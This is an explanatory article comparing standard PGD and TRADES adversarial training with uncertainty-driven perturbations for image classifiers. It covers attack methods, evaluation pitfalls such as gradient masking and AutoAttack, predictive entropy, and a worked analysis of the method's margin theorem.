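# Uncertainty-based and standard adversarial training: trade-offs in accuracy and robustness

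## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and predictive uncertainty

Adversarial training aims to make a machine-learning classifier resistant to small, deliberate changes in its input. During training, an algorithm alters each input (an image in most of this research) to make the classifier fail, and the classifier then learns from the altered input with its original label. In the standard form, the algorithm searches for the change that most raises the loss, which measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. In a newer form, it searches for the change that makes the classifier least certain of its answer. Manunza's master's thesis, *On the Impact of Adversarial Training on Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), introduced these changes as uncertainty-targeted attacks. *Increasing the Classification Margin with Uncertainty Driven Perturbations* (Pagliardini, Manunza and colleagues, 2022),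 a later paper from largely the same group, called them uncertainty-driven perturbations (UDP). Researchers hope that training with them can make a classifier resistant with less loss of accuracy on ordinary images than in standard adversarial training.

The classifiers are neural networks that take an image as a list of numbers and return one score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest probability is the prediction. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class y and the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0.105 when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, and 2.303 when it gives it 0.1. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights (how the loss would change with a small change in each weight) and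 adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker can instead keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels to find which way to change each pixel to increase the loss.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation radius

For an image x that the network correctly assigns to class c, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as any valid image z that the network assigns to a different class and whose distance from x is at most ε, the perturbation radius. The meaning of ε depends on how distance is measured, and two measures dominate the literature.

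The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single number in the image. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the usual setting for small colour images, therefore lets each colour value rise or fall by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so an attacker may change all 3,072 values at once. Some papers write this radius as 8, on the original scale, and others as 0.031, which *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) equates with 8/256. The difference between 8/255 and 8/256 is negligible.

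The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74. Croce and Hein test CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. An attacker can reach that radius by changing every value by a little over 2/255 or a single value by half its range, so a radius in one norm does not convert into a radius in the other.

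Small changes to an input can overturn a prediction because their effects add up across many input values. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains this using a linear score, the sum of each input value times its weight. If the attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average magnitude m, the score shifts by εmn. With ε = 8/255, n = 3,072 and m = 0.1, the shift is about 9.6, easily enough to overturn a prediction. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports a network that classified 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 6.4% after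 a one-step attack with a radius of 0.3.

### The min-max objective, FGSM and PGD

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small. Mądry and colleagues put an adversary inside that average:

min over θ of E₍x,y₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation and E₍x,y₎ is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the permitted δ that gives the highest loss under the current weights. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. In practice, the algorithm perturbs a batch of images, takes one ordinary training step with the perturbed images held fixed, and then attacks the updated network on the next batch. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the training depends on how well the attack approximates the solution.

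The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, does it in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss against the true label, and backpropagates to find the gradient for each pixel value. The attacker then raises values with a positive gradient by ε and lowers values with a negative gradient by ε, ignoring the gradient's size. If the loss were exactly linear, this would increase it as much as possible under an ℓ∞ limit, which lets each value change by up to ε regardless of the others. A deep network's loss is approximately linear only near x, so a full step of ε may overshoot. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method was designed for speed, not to find the best possible perturbation.

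Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is projection, which moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. The method is called "descent" even though the attacker increases the loss, because increasing L is the same as decreasing −L. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8, α = 2 and seven steps, on the 0-to-255 scale, from a random starting point within the radius. Suppose a colour value is 100 in the original image, so it can range from 92 to 108, and the random start puts it at 103. If the gradient sign is positive each time, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, and projection pulls it back to 108. If the sign later flips because other pixels have changed, the value can come down again, a correction FGSM cannot make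 because it takes only one step.

Standard adversarial training usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to generate the adversarial examples it trains on. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier trained a digit classifier on an equal mix of clean and fast gradient sign method (FGSM) losses, which cut its error on FGSM inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM inputs at large radii had no robustness to PGD.

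### TRADES

A widely used alternative separates the two aims that the min-max objective runs together. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call their method TRADES, and its objective is:

min over f of E₍x,y₎ [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's vector of class probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalises disagreement between the network's predictions on the clean image and on a perturbed one. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) writes the second term with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the distributions p and q are the same and grows as they become more different.

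The inner search uses the same signed steps and projection as PGD, but first adds a tiny amount of random noise to x. Without the noise, the search would not move, because the disagreement at x is zero, its lowest possible value, and so the gradient there is also zero. After the search, a single training step lowers both terms together.

The label y appears only in the first term, so TRADES can use unlabelled images to estimate its second term, as Zhang and colleagues note. TRADES already had a perturbation that needs no label in 2019, although this is sometimes taken for the distinguishing feature of UDP, the newer method.

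The weight 1/λ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness, so a single training method can produce quite different trade-offs. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack of radius 0.031 rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.31% to 81.72%.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and weak attacks

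Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack. A robust accuracy figure is meaningful only for a stated attack and radius.

Robust accuracy depends on both the perturbation radius ε and the attack. At ε = 0 it equals clean accuracy. On a 0-to-1 scale, an ℓ∞ radius above 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, as Mądry and colleagues remark about an earlier study that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. Mądry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 model scored 87.3% on clean images. With ε = 8 in every attack, it scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. It scored 86.0% when the seven-step attack took its gradients from a second network of the same design trained only on clean images.

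All of these are upper bounds on the share of images for which no permitted perturbation changes the answer, because an image that survives one attack may still be vulnerable to another. A model can also appear robust because of gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the gradients are no longer a useful guide to finding them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of those completely and one partially. Adversarial training with PGD was among the defences they did not find to rely on it.

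Croce and Hein describe one way masking can arise by accident. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss includes a factor that shrinks as the probability of the true class nears 1. If a network produces very large logits, the computer rounds that probability to exactly 1, so the gradient becomes exactly zero and PGD has no gradient to use. Dividing all the logits by a constant restores the gradients without changing any predictions. When they did this to one published model, its robustness as measured by PGD dropped sharply.

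Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- One-step attacks beat multi-step ones.
- Black-box attacks, which see only the network's outputs, beat white-box attacks, which have full access to it.
- An attack with no limit on its radius still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger radius does not bring more successes.

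A model that shows none of the signs on the checklist can still have masked gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to the habit of using the checklist as a sufficient test.

### AutoAttack

The common remedy is to use a fixed set of different attacks. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four such attacks and fixed all their settings so that users can't tune them badly.

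The first attack is APGD-CE, a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled. The second, targeted APGD-DLR, adjusts its steps in the same way but replaces the loss with a ratio of differences between logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change this ratio, which removes the rounding failure. The attack targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The last, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that uses no gradients. It tries random changes for up to 5,000 queries and keeps those that help. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks.

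Combining different attacks is worth the extra computation. One CIFAR-10 model in the evaluation kept 89.48% accuracy under APGD-CE but 0.00% under APGD-DLR. On another, FAB changed no correct predictions, while Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one of the 49 models without random components, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The model of Mądry and colleagues dropped only 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

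TRADES, which researchers often use as a baseline, can also produce gradient masking. Li and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds. One run scored 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack, a normal gap. Another scored 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. At those settings, seven in ten runs showed masking; a larger batch or a heavier weight on the robustness term removed it. Comparing two training methods by PGD alone can therefore rank them in the wrong order.

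### Measuring uncertainty

The newer form of training needs a number for how unsure a network is, and Pagliardini and colleagues use predictive entropy:

H(x) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

The sum runs over the classes, and p_c is the predicted probability of class c. The entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability. It is log 2 (0.693) for two equally likely classes and log 10 (2.303) for ten, which is the maximum for a ten-class problem. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.325. Entropy does not depend on the true label, so a confident wrong prediction has the same low entropy as an equally confident correct one.

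With two classes, entropy peaks exactly at the decision boundary, where the prediction changes from one class to the other. With ten classes, entropy at a boundary can be well below its maximum. For example, an image with its probability split evenly between cat and dog, and none on the other eight classes, has an entropy of 0.693, less than a third of the maximum.

High entropy can come from aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, and a single network's probabilities do not show which. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. For example, a smudged digit may be a 4 or a 9, and more training images will not resolve the ambiguity. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model, because the training data were too few or too far from the input to determine the answer. More data can reduce it.

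An ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same task, can be used to estimate how much predictive uncertainty comes from the data and how much from the model. Its members tend to agree where the data determine the answer and may disagree elsewhere. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' averaged probabilities. The average of their individual entropies estimates the data part, and the remainder, known as the mutual information, estimates the model part. For example, if two members both assign 0.5 to each of two classes, the total and individual entropies are all 0.693, so the mutual information is zero. If one member instead assigns 0.99 to the first class and the other assigns 0.99 to the second, the total entropy is still 0.693, but each member's own entropy is only 0.056, so the mutual information is 0.637. Manunza tracks mutual information alongside entropy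 during training.

Training an ensemble of networks takes a lot of compute, and Monte Carlo dropout imitates one with a single network. Dropout, originally introduced to prevent overfitting, switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Users normally disable it after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The same image goes through the network several times with different units off, and the outputs are treated as the predictions of separate ensemble members. This requires training only one network, but each prediction still takes several passes. Pagliardini and colleagues' method can use an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout or a single network. With a single network, it maximises the entropy of the network's output and cannot distinguish uncertainty caused by noise in the data from uncertainty about the model itself.

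### One search procedure, different quantities

The entropy H, like the loss, has a gradient with respect to the pixels. UDP can therefore follow the same procedure as PGD, taking signed gradient steps of size α and projecting after each one, but maximize H instead of the loss.

| Training method | Quantity the perturbation maximises | Does the search use the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (FGSM, PGD) | Loss on the true label | Yes |
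| TRADES | Disagreement between clean and perturbed predictions | No |
| UDP | Predictive entropy | No |

The searches in the last two rows do not use the label, but training still does. After a UDP search finds a perturbed image, the network learns to give that image the original's label.

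## How training against uncertainty works, and the case for it

Pagliardini and colleagues argue for UDP on the grounds that uncertainty peaks at the decision boundary. A search for high uncertainty should therefore stop there, whereas a search for high loss continues into the other class. They expect UDP to push the boundary further from the training data and to make training less sensitive to the choice of radius.

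### From uncertainty-targeted attacks to UDP

The method began in Manunza's thesis at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, with two of the later paper's authors as advisors. Manunza first asked whether the images that ordinary attacks can exploit are also the ones on which a network is unsure. Experiments on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, supported this idea: the network's estimated uncertainty was higher on average for PGD-perturbed images than for clean ones. Manunza then used uncertainty to guide the search for perturbations. The correlation gave a reason to try this but did not guarantee that it would work, since a network can be uncertain about an input without misclassifying it.

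Manunza uses "uncertainty-targeted attacks" (UTA) to mean attacks that maximise a model's uncertainty, whereas a targeted attack usually pushes an image towards a particular wrong class. Manunza's thesis describes two versions, one that maximises only the epistemic part of the uncertainty and one that maximises the full predictive entropy. With Monte Carlo dropout on MNIST, the two gave similar results. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Uncertainty Targeted Attacks* (2021), a poster listed by a workshop at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, also uses the term.

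By February 2022 the emphasis had shifted away from robustness and toward the margin and accuracy on new data. Claims about clean accuracy also became more careful. According to Manunza's summary, the approach does not reduce it, but Pagliardini and colleagues report that it falls as the training radius grows, though less than with PGD or TRADES.

The 2022 preprint has two versions, dated 11 and 28 February, and no third had appeared by August 2025. It can look like two papers because it has two titles. The preprint server lists it as Pagliardini, Manunza and colleagues (2022), *Improving Generalization via Uncertainty Driven Perturbations*, while the PDFs of both versions carry the title about the classification margin. The abstracts also differ. The PDF abstract states that uncertainty-guided perturbations "do not cross the decision boundary". The abstract in the listing makes the milder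 claim that the uncertainty estimate is highest at the boundary, and adds that UDP led nonlinear models to learn a more exhaustive set of features. Both abstracts claim that UDP achieves the maximum margin on linear models, and neither gives any numbers.

### The algorithm, line by line

The pseudocode covers a single network. Its inputs are a radius ε, a search step size α, a maximum number of search steps K and a learning rate η for the weights. One round of training runs as follows.

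1. Draw an image x with its label y, and set the perturbation δ to zero.
2. Draw a whole number k at random from 1 to K − 1. Each image gets its own k.
3. Run x + δ through the network and compute the predictive entropy H of its output.
4. Backpropagate H to the pixels and update the perturbation, with the same projection Π as in PGD: δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇ₓH) ).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the counter reaches k.
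6. Hold the perturbed image fixed and update the weights with the original label: θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y).

The pseudocode has two small oddities that implementers should know about, though neither affects the idea. The counter starts at 0 and runs through k, so a literal reading gives k + 1 search steps. The last line labels the perturbation with K, although the loop ends at k.

Besides the entropy, the random number of steps in line 2 is the only important difference from PGD. If every search ran to the boundary, the perturbed images of both classes would collect in the same place with opposite labels, giving the network no information about which way to move the boundary. Stopping some searches early spreads the perturbed images between the original data and the boundary. Pagliardini and colleagues say that their convergence result depends on this spread. They could have run every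 search to the end and then redistributed the points, but drawing k at random takes less computation.

The search perturbs an image to raise the network's uncertainty, but training on that image with its original label makes the network more confident about it. UDP uses entropy only to choose how to perturb the training images. An older technique adds a reward for high entropy to the training objective itself, which changes the weights so that the network becomes less confident in general.

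Pagliardini and colleagues present the method in two forms. UDP-PGD trains on the perturbed images alone, as in the steps above:

min over θ of E₍x,y₎ [ L(θ, x + δ_u, y) ], where δ_u maximises H(x + δ) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

UDPR keeps the clean image and adds the perturbed one with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

min over θ of E₍x,y₎ [ L(θ, x, y) + λ · L(θ, x + δ_u, y) ]

With λ = 0.5, the clean image counts twice as much as the perturbed one. TRADES inspired the second term, but UDPR compares the perturbed prediction with the true label, while TRADES compares it with the clean prediction. In that respect, UDPR is closer to the mixture of clean and FGSM losses that Goodfellow and colleagues used in 2014. The TRADES penalty could also be combined with a perturbation found by entropy, which Pagliardini and colleagues leave for later work.

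With an ensemble, either form maximises the entropy of the averaged probabilities. The main experiments use a single network to keep the comparison with PGD and TRADES fair.

### Perturbing the network's internal representation

The search need not act on pixels. A classifier can be split into an encoder, which turns the image into an internal list of numbers (its latent representation), and a final part that turns those numbers into logits. The latent form of UDP leaves the image alone and adds δ to the encoder's output:

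δ_u maximises H( E(x) + δ ) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here E(x) is the encoder's output. The search only requires backpropagating the entropy gradient to that output. The weight update then trains the encoder and the rest of the network together.

The motive comes from earlier research on the data manifold, the set of inputs that resemble real data. Manunza explains that pixel attacks can push an image off this manifold, and that training on perturbations that stay on it improved accuracy on synthetic data. That research used a generative model, which can turn an altered representation back into an image. The latent form has the same motive but uses an ordinary classifier cut in two. Without a decoder, it can't guarantee that an altered representation corresponds to any possible image.

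Pagliardini and colleagues tested this form with only 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images. They split a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, after its last convolutional layer and ran 20 search steps of size 0.01. The radius is 0.2 in their text and 2 in their results table, but the difference has no effect at these settings because 20 steps of 0.01 cannot move any value by more than 0.2. The radius is measured in the encoder's own units, so it does not correspond to a fixed amount of visible change, and an encoder that learns to produce larger numbers could make the same radius less important.

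### Entropy and loss gradients with two classes

With two classes, we can use calculus to show exactly where UDP and PGD differ. Let z be the true class's logit minus the other class's, and let p = σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) be the probability of the true class. The decision boundary is at z = 0, where p = 0.5. The prediction is correct when z is positive and wrong when z is negative.

The entropy is H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Differentiating with respect to p gives log((1 − p)/p), which equals −z. The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). By the chain rule:

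dH/dz = −z · p(1 − p)

The loss on the true class is L = −log p, and the same steps give:

dL/dz = −(1 − p)

The loss derivative is negative for every z, so raising the loss always means lowering z. Raising the entropy instead means moving z towards zero, because the entropy derivative has the opposite sign to z.

| Logit z | Probability p of the true class | dL/dz | dH/dz | PGD moves z | UDP moves z |
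|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | −0.119 | −0.210 | down, towards the boundary | down, towards the boundary |
| −1 | 0.269 | −0.731 | +0.197 | down, away from the boundary | up, towards the boundary |

Both methods multiply these derivatives by the same vector, ∇ₓz, which describes how the logit responds to each pixel, and then keep only the signs. At z = 2 the two derivatives have different sizes but the same sign, so UDP and PGD change every pixel in the same direction by the same amount. With the same starting point and settings, the two searches take identical steps until they reach the boundary.

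Suppose each search step changes the logit by 0.6 and the radius is large enough not to limit the search. Starting from z = 2, PGD moves the logit to 1.4, 0.8, 0.2, −0.4, −1.0 and −1.6. UDP moves it to 1.4, 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4, then keeps alternating between 0.2 and −0.4. UDP can therefore cross the boundary, but by no more than one step as long as the logit behaves regularly. A smaller α gives a smaller overshoot. A single-step version with α equal to ε has no later step to correct an overshoot.

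The methods differ most on training images that the network already gets wrong. For example, a clean image with z = −1 has a loss of 1.313. The loss rises to 2.127 if PGD moves the image to z = −2, but falls to 0.693 if UDP moves it to the boundary, so UDP's perturbed image is easier for the network than the original. The size of the loss's slope, which determines how strongly the image affects the weights through its logit, is 0.881 after PGD, 0.731 with no perturbation and 0.5 after UDP.

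UDP-PGD therefore puts less pressure on the network to correct a mistake than ordinary training does. This could help when the label is wrong or the image is ambiguous, because pushing such an image deeper into the other class mostly teaches the network an error. But it could hurt learning from images that are only difficult. UDPR reduces this risk because its objective keeps the full loss on the clean image.

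All of this depends on having two classes. With ten, entropy is not generally highest at the boundary, so the search may lead elsewhere.

### Simplicity bias and the margin

The case for stopping at the boundary starts from a broader concern about simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple models even when the data support richer ones. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training procedure, updates the weights using a small random batch of examples at a time. When a straight line can separate the data, SGD is known to lead a linear classifier to the line with the largest margin. As Pagliardini and colleagues recount, Shah and colleagues proved in 2020 that this result does not extend to nonlinear networks. In their counterexample, a network needs all the input coordinates to reach the largest margin, but the trained network uses only one.

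A network that relies on one feature can classify every training point correctly and still place its boundary very close to some of them, so that a small change in that feature changes the answer. Pagliardini and colleagues treat simplicity bias and poor robustness as related problems and propose a larger margin between the boundary and the training points as a remedy for both. They acknowledge that other researchers see this bias as helpful, because simpler boundaries may work better on new data.

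The margin of a single point is its distance to the nearest boundary. The paper defines the margin of the whole classifier as the largest of these distances. This is probably a slip for the smallest, which is the usual definition and the one under which its arguments make sense. Under the paper's definition, a classifier whose boundary touches one training point could still have a large margin because another point is far away.

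A second argument concerns epistemic uncertainty, which is high where plausible networks disagree. A labelled example on which they disagree rules out more of them than one on which they agree, so Pagliardini and colleagues reason that perturbations with high epistemic uncertainty should narrow the choice of network efficiently. The argument suits an ensemble better than the single network in the main experiments, because a single network's entropy does not isolate epistemic uncertainty.

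### Uneven distances between classes

Standard adversarial training assumes that every point within ε of a training point belongs to that point's class. This is easy to satisfy when the classes are far apart everywhere, but Pagliardini and colleagues point out that distances between classes can vary a lot within one dataset, while ε is the same for every training point.

Suppose points of opposite classes are 0.2 apart in one region and 2 apart in another. The ideal boundary lies 0.1 from the points in the first region and 1 from those in the second. A training radius of 0.1 is safe in the first region. In the second, successful training with that radius only keeps the boundary at least 0.1 from each point, which leaves a band 1.8 wide where the boundary may lie anywhere. A radius of 0.5 narrows that band to 1. But in the first region, it lets PGD move a point past the ideal boundary, and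 even past its neighbour of the other class. The point keeps its original label, so the network trains on a wrongly labelled example.

UDP can use the radius of 0.5 in both regions if its searches stop at the boundary. The radius then sets only the maximum distance, so a point moves about 0.1 in the close region and up to 0.5 in the wide region. However, the search stops at the network's current boundary, which may not be the ideal one. If the current boundary is too close to the other class, UDP can still move a point beyond the ideal boundary, though not far beyond the current one.

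Two simulated two-dimensional datasets illustrate the argument. In Narrow Corridor, the gap between the two classes widens from the bottom left to the top right. Ordinary training produced a boundary that passed close to the data. PGD and TRADES produced a poor boundary at the wide end when the radius was small enough for the narrow end, and misclassified training points at the narrow end when the radius was larger. UDP-PGD used a radius twice as large and found a boundary close to the maximum margin. Pagliardini and colleagues also varied the radius from 0.05 to 0.45 with ten search steps of 0.05, enough to reach the full radius in every case.

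The other dataset, LMS-5 ("linear and multiple 5-slabs"), comes from Shah and colleagues. One coordinate alone separates the classes perfectly, but with a small margin. The classes alternate in bands along the other coordinate, so a network has to learn a more complicated boundary to use it. At the largest radius that respected the same-class assumption, PGD and TRADES did not recover the maximum-margin boundary. UDP came close to it with a larger radius.

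These results are plotted boundaries, without measured margins, on datasets that the researchers designed or chose to expose the weakness in question. They are good evidence that the mechanism can work as described. The LMS-5 comparison also gives UDP a larger radius than its rivals, which is fair only if the rivals cannot use a larger one. Results on Narrow Corridor and on a simpler dataset with two regions of different widths suggest that they cannot. On the simpler dataset, PGD with a large radius moved points across the boundary and made the boundary swing back and forth during training, while the boundary under UDP moved less.

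Pagliardini and colleagues repeated the two-region experiment with a different measure of uncertainty, based on Gaussian processes. Under this measure, uncertainty tends to be high far from the training data as well as near a boundary. With a radius of 1 and steps of 0.1, PGD training produced a classifier that failed on the data, while UDP training preserved a good boundary. But some UDP perturbations moved points away from the boundary into empty areas of the input space. Whether UDP perturbations stop at the boundary therefore depends on the uncertainty estimate. With an estimate like this one, UDP may train the network to extend a label into regions with no training data.

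For real images, the paper includes a histogram of the distance from each CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest image of another class. The distances vary considerably, as they must for the argument to hold. However, the histogram uses normalised Euclidean distance, while the training radius is an ℓ∞ limit on the change to each pixel value, so the histogram does not show that a usual training radius is too large for any of the images.

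The training radii chosen in the experiments fit the claim better. When Pagliardini and colleagues selected settings by robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation (extra training images made by altering existing ones), the best training radius was 0.02 for PGD and 0.06 for UDP-PGD. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, it was 0.2 for PGD and 0.5 for UDP-PGD. At a radius of 0.5, the permitted perturbations can turn any image uniform grey, so no classifier could be right on all of them. UDP still trained a working classifier, which suggests that its searches do not produce the worst of those perturbations. Training at the same ε is therefore not necessarily equally demanding under the two methods.

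### The one-dimensional theorem

The toy experiments show UDP reaching a large margin in particular cases. Pagliardini and colleagues also give a proof for a very simple classifier, a single threshold b on one-dimensional data. The threshold lies between the two class means, μ₁ and the larger μ₂, and the best threshold in this setting is their midpoint, b* = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2.

Let b_n be the threshold after n updates, and draw one point from each class, x₁ and x₂. UDP moves each point some way towards the current threshold:

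x̃₁ = βx₁ + (1 − β)b_n and x̃₂ = γx₂ + (1 − γ)b_n

The fractions β and γ lie between 0 and 1 and depend on the random number of search steps. The proof assumes that each averages one half, so on average x̃₁ is at (μ₁ + b_n)/2 and x̃₂ is at (μ₂ + b_n)/2.

An oracle, an idealised procedure that stands in for the training algorithm, now returns a point b̃ drawn uniformly from between x̃₁ and x̃₂. Its average position is halfway between their averages:

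E[b̃] = (μ₁ + μ₂ + 2b_n)/4 = (b* + b_n)/2

The threshold moves a fraction η of the way towards that point, so b_{n+1} = b_n + η(b̃ − b_n). Taking the average and subtracting b* from both sides gives:

E[b_{n+1}] − b* = (1 − η/2)(b_n − b*)

Since η is between 0 and 1, the factor 1 − η/2 is less than 1, so the expected gap to the midpoint shrinks with every update.

If the means are 0 and 4, their midpoint is 2. With a starting threshold of 3 and η = 0.5, the perturbed points are on average at 1.5 and 3.5, and the oracle's point is on average at 2.5. The threshold moves halfway to the oracle's point, to 2.75, so the gap between the threshold and the midpoint falls from 1 to 0.75. The expected gap is 0.5625 after two updates and about 0.056 after ten.

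PGD can fail badly in the same setting. With a radius of 3, it moves the first class from 0 to 3 and the second from 4 to 1, which reverses their order. A network that learns these perturbed classes correctly will misclassify both original means. The loss then rises in the opposite direction, so the next search moves the points to −3 and 7, and training on those restores the right order. A network could alternate between the two states, much like the swinging boundary in the toy experiment. With means of −1 and 1, as in the paper's main text, this problem begins when the radius exceeds 1.

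### How far the theorem reaches

Under the theorem, UDP has an advantage only when the radius is too large for PGD. Let m be the average of β and γ. The same derivation then shows that each update multiplies the expected gap by 1 − ηm. For UDP, m is 0.5. For training on clean points, m is 1, so the factor is 1 − η, and the gap in the example would halve at each update instead of falling by a quarter. PGD with a safe radius also has the factor 1 − η, because it moves the two classes inwards by equal amounts and leaves their midpoint unchanged. UDP therefore approaches the midpoint more slowly than either method under the theorem's assumptions. If every UDP search ended exactly at the boundary, m would be 0 and the threshold would never move, which confirms that the number of steps needs to be random.

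The result describes an average over many possible runs. With a fixed η, a single run keeps fluctuating. If the threshold in the example is already at 2 and all the data lie at their class means, the next update still moves it by a root-mean-square distance of about 0.37. A smaller η reduces the fluctuation, but the threshold settles completely only if η shrinks over time, a case the theorem does not cover.

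The oracle is the largest simplification. Real training updates the weights using the gradient of the loss on the perturbed points, but the proof uses neither the gradient nor the loss. Pagliardini and colleagues call their oracle a weaker requirement than SGD, which already finds the largest margin on clean data of this kind. But the theorem does not establish what SGD does when it trains on perturbed points that keep moving.

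The algorithm also does not guarantee that β and γ average one half. With 30 search steps of 0.1, for example, a point 3 away from the boundary can end anywhere along the route, as the proof requires. A point 1 away arrives after ten steps and spends the rest of a long search beside the boundary, so its average β is far below one half. The exact shrinking factor therefore no longer holds, but the midpoint is still the equilibrium in a symmetrical problem, because points further from the threshold still end up further from it on average.

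The midpoint between the class means is not always the maximum-margin threshold either. For example, if one class has points at −1, 0 and 1 and the other has points at 3.8, 4 and 4.2, the means are 0 and 4, so the theorem gives a threshold of 2. The maximum-margin threshold is 2.4, halfway between the nearest opposing points, 1 and 3.8. The two thresholds agree only when each class extends equally far from its mean toward the other. The paper's main text describes the data as two Gaussian distributions (bell curves) and also as linearly separable, but Gaussians always overlap a little. With the paper's means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation just under 0.5, about 2% of each class falls on the wrong side of the midpoint.

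The paper words this result differently in different places. The theorem in the main text states that UDP "in expectation tends to move towards" the maximum-margin classifier, which is close to what the proof shows. The appendix states that UDP converges to it. The abstract states that UDP is guaranteed to achieve the maximum-margin boundary on linear models, which can have any number of dimensions. A classifier in one dimension has only a position to learn, but one in two or more dimensions must also learn the direction of the line or plane, and a wrong direction can ruin the margin even when the position is right. The theorem doesn't address direction, and it doesn't cover LMS-5, where the difficulty lies in using more than one coordinate.

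## The case for training against the highest loss

The case for standard adversarial training starts from security. An attacker who can change an image by up to ε will choose the change that does the most damage, so a classifier is safe on that image only if it answers correctly for every permitted change. Mądry and colleagues therefore state the guarantee they want before choosing a training method. If the loss is small at the worst permitted input, it is small at all the others, so no permitted attack can succeed.

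### What a low worst-case loss guarantees

When a network misclassifies an input, some wrong class has at least as much probability as the true one, so the true class has a probability of at most 0.5 and the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.693. If the worst-case loss on an image is below 0.693, no permitted attack on that image can succeed. The share of images open to attack is therefore at most the average worst-case loss divided by 0.693, so an average of 0.07 would cap that share at about 10%.

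With two classes, an exact search for the highest entropy would support the same bound, because it would reach the decision boundary whenever the boundary passed within the radius. With ten classes it would not, because it can miss a successful attack within the radius, and the network never trains on that attack. Suppose one permitted change to a cat image gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and spreads the other 0.4 evenly over nine classes, while another gives "dog" 0.9 and "cat" 0.1. The first prediction has an entropy of 1.552 and a loss of 0.511, and the second has an entropy of 0.325 and a loss of 2.303. An entropy search would select the first change, where the network is right, while a loss search would select the second, where it is wrong.

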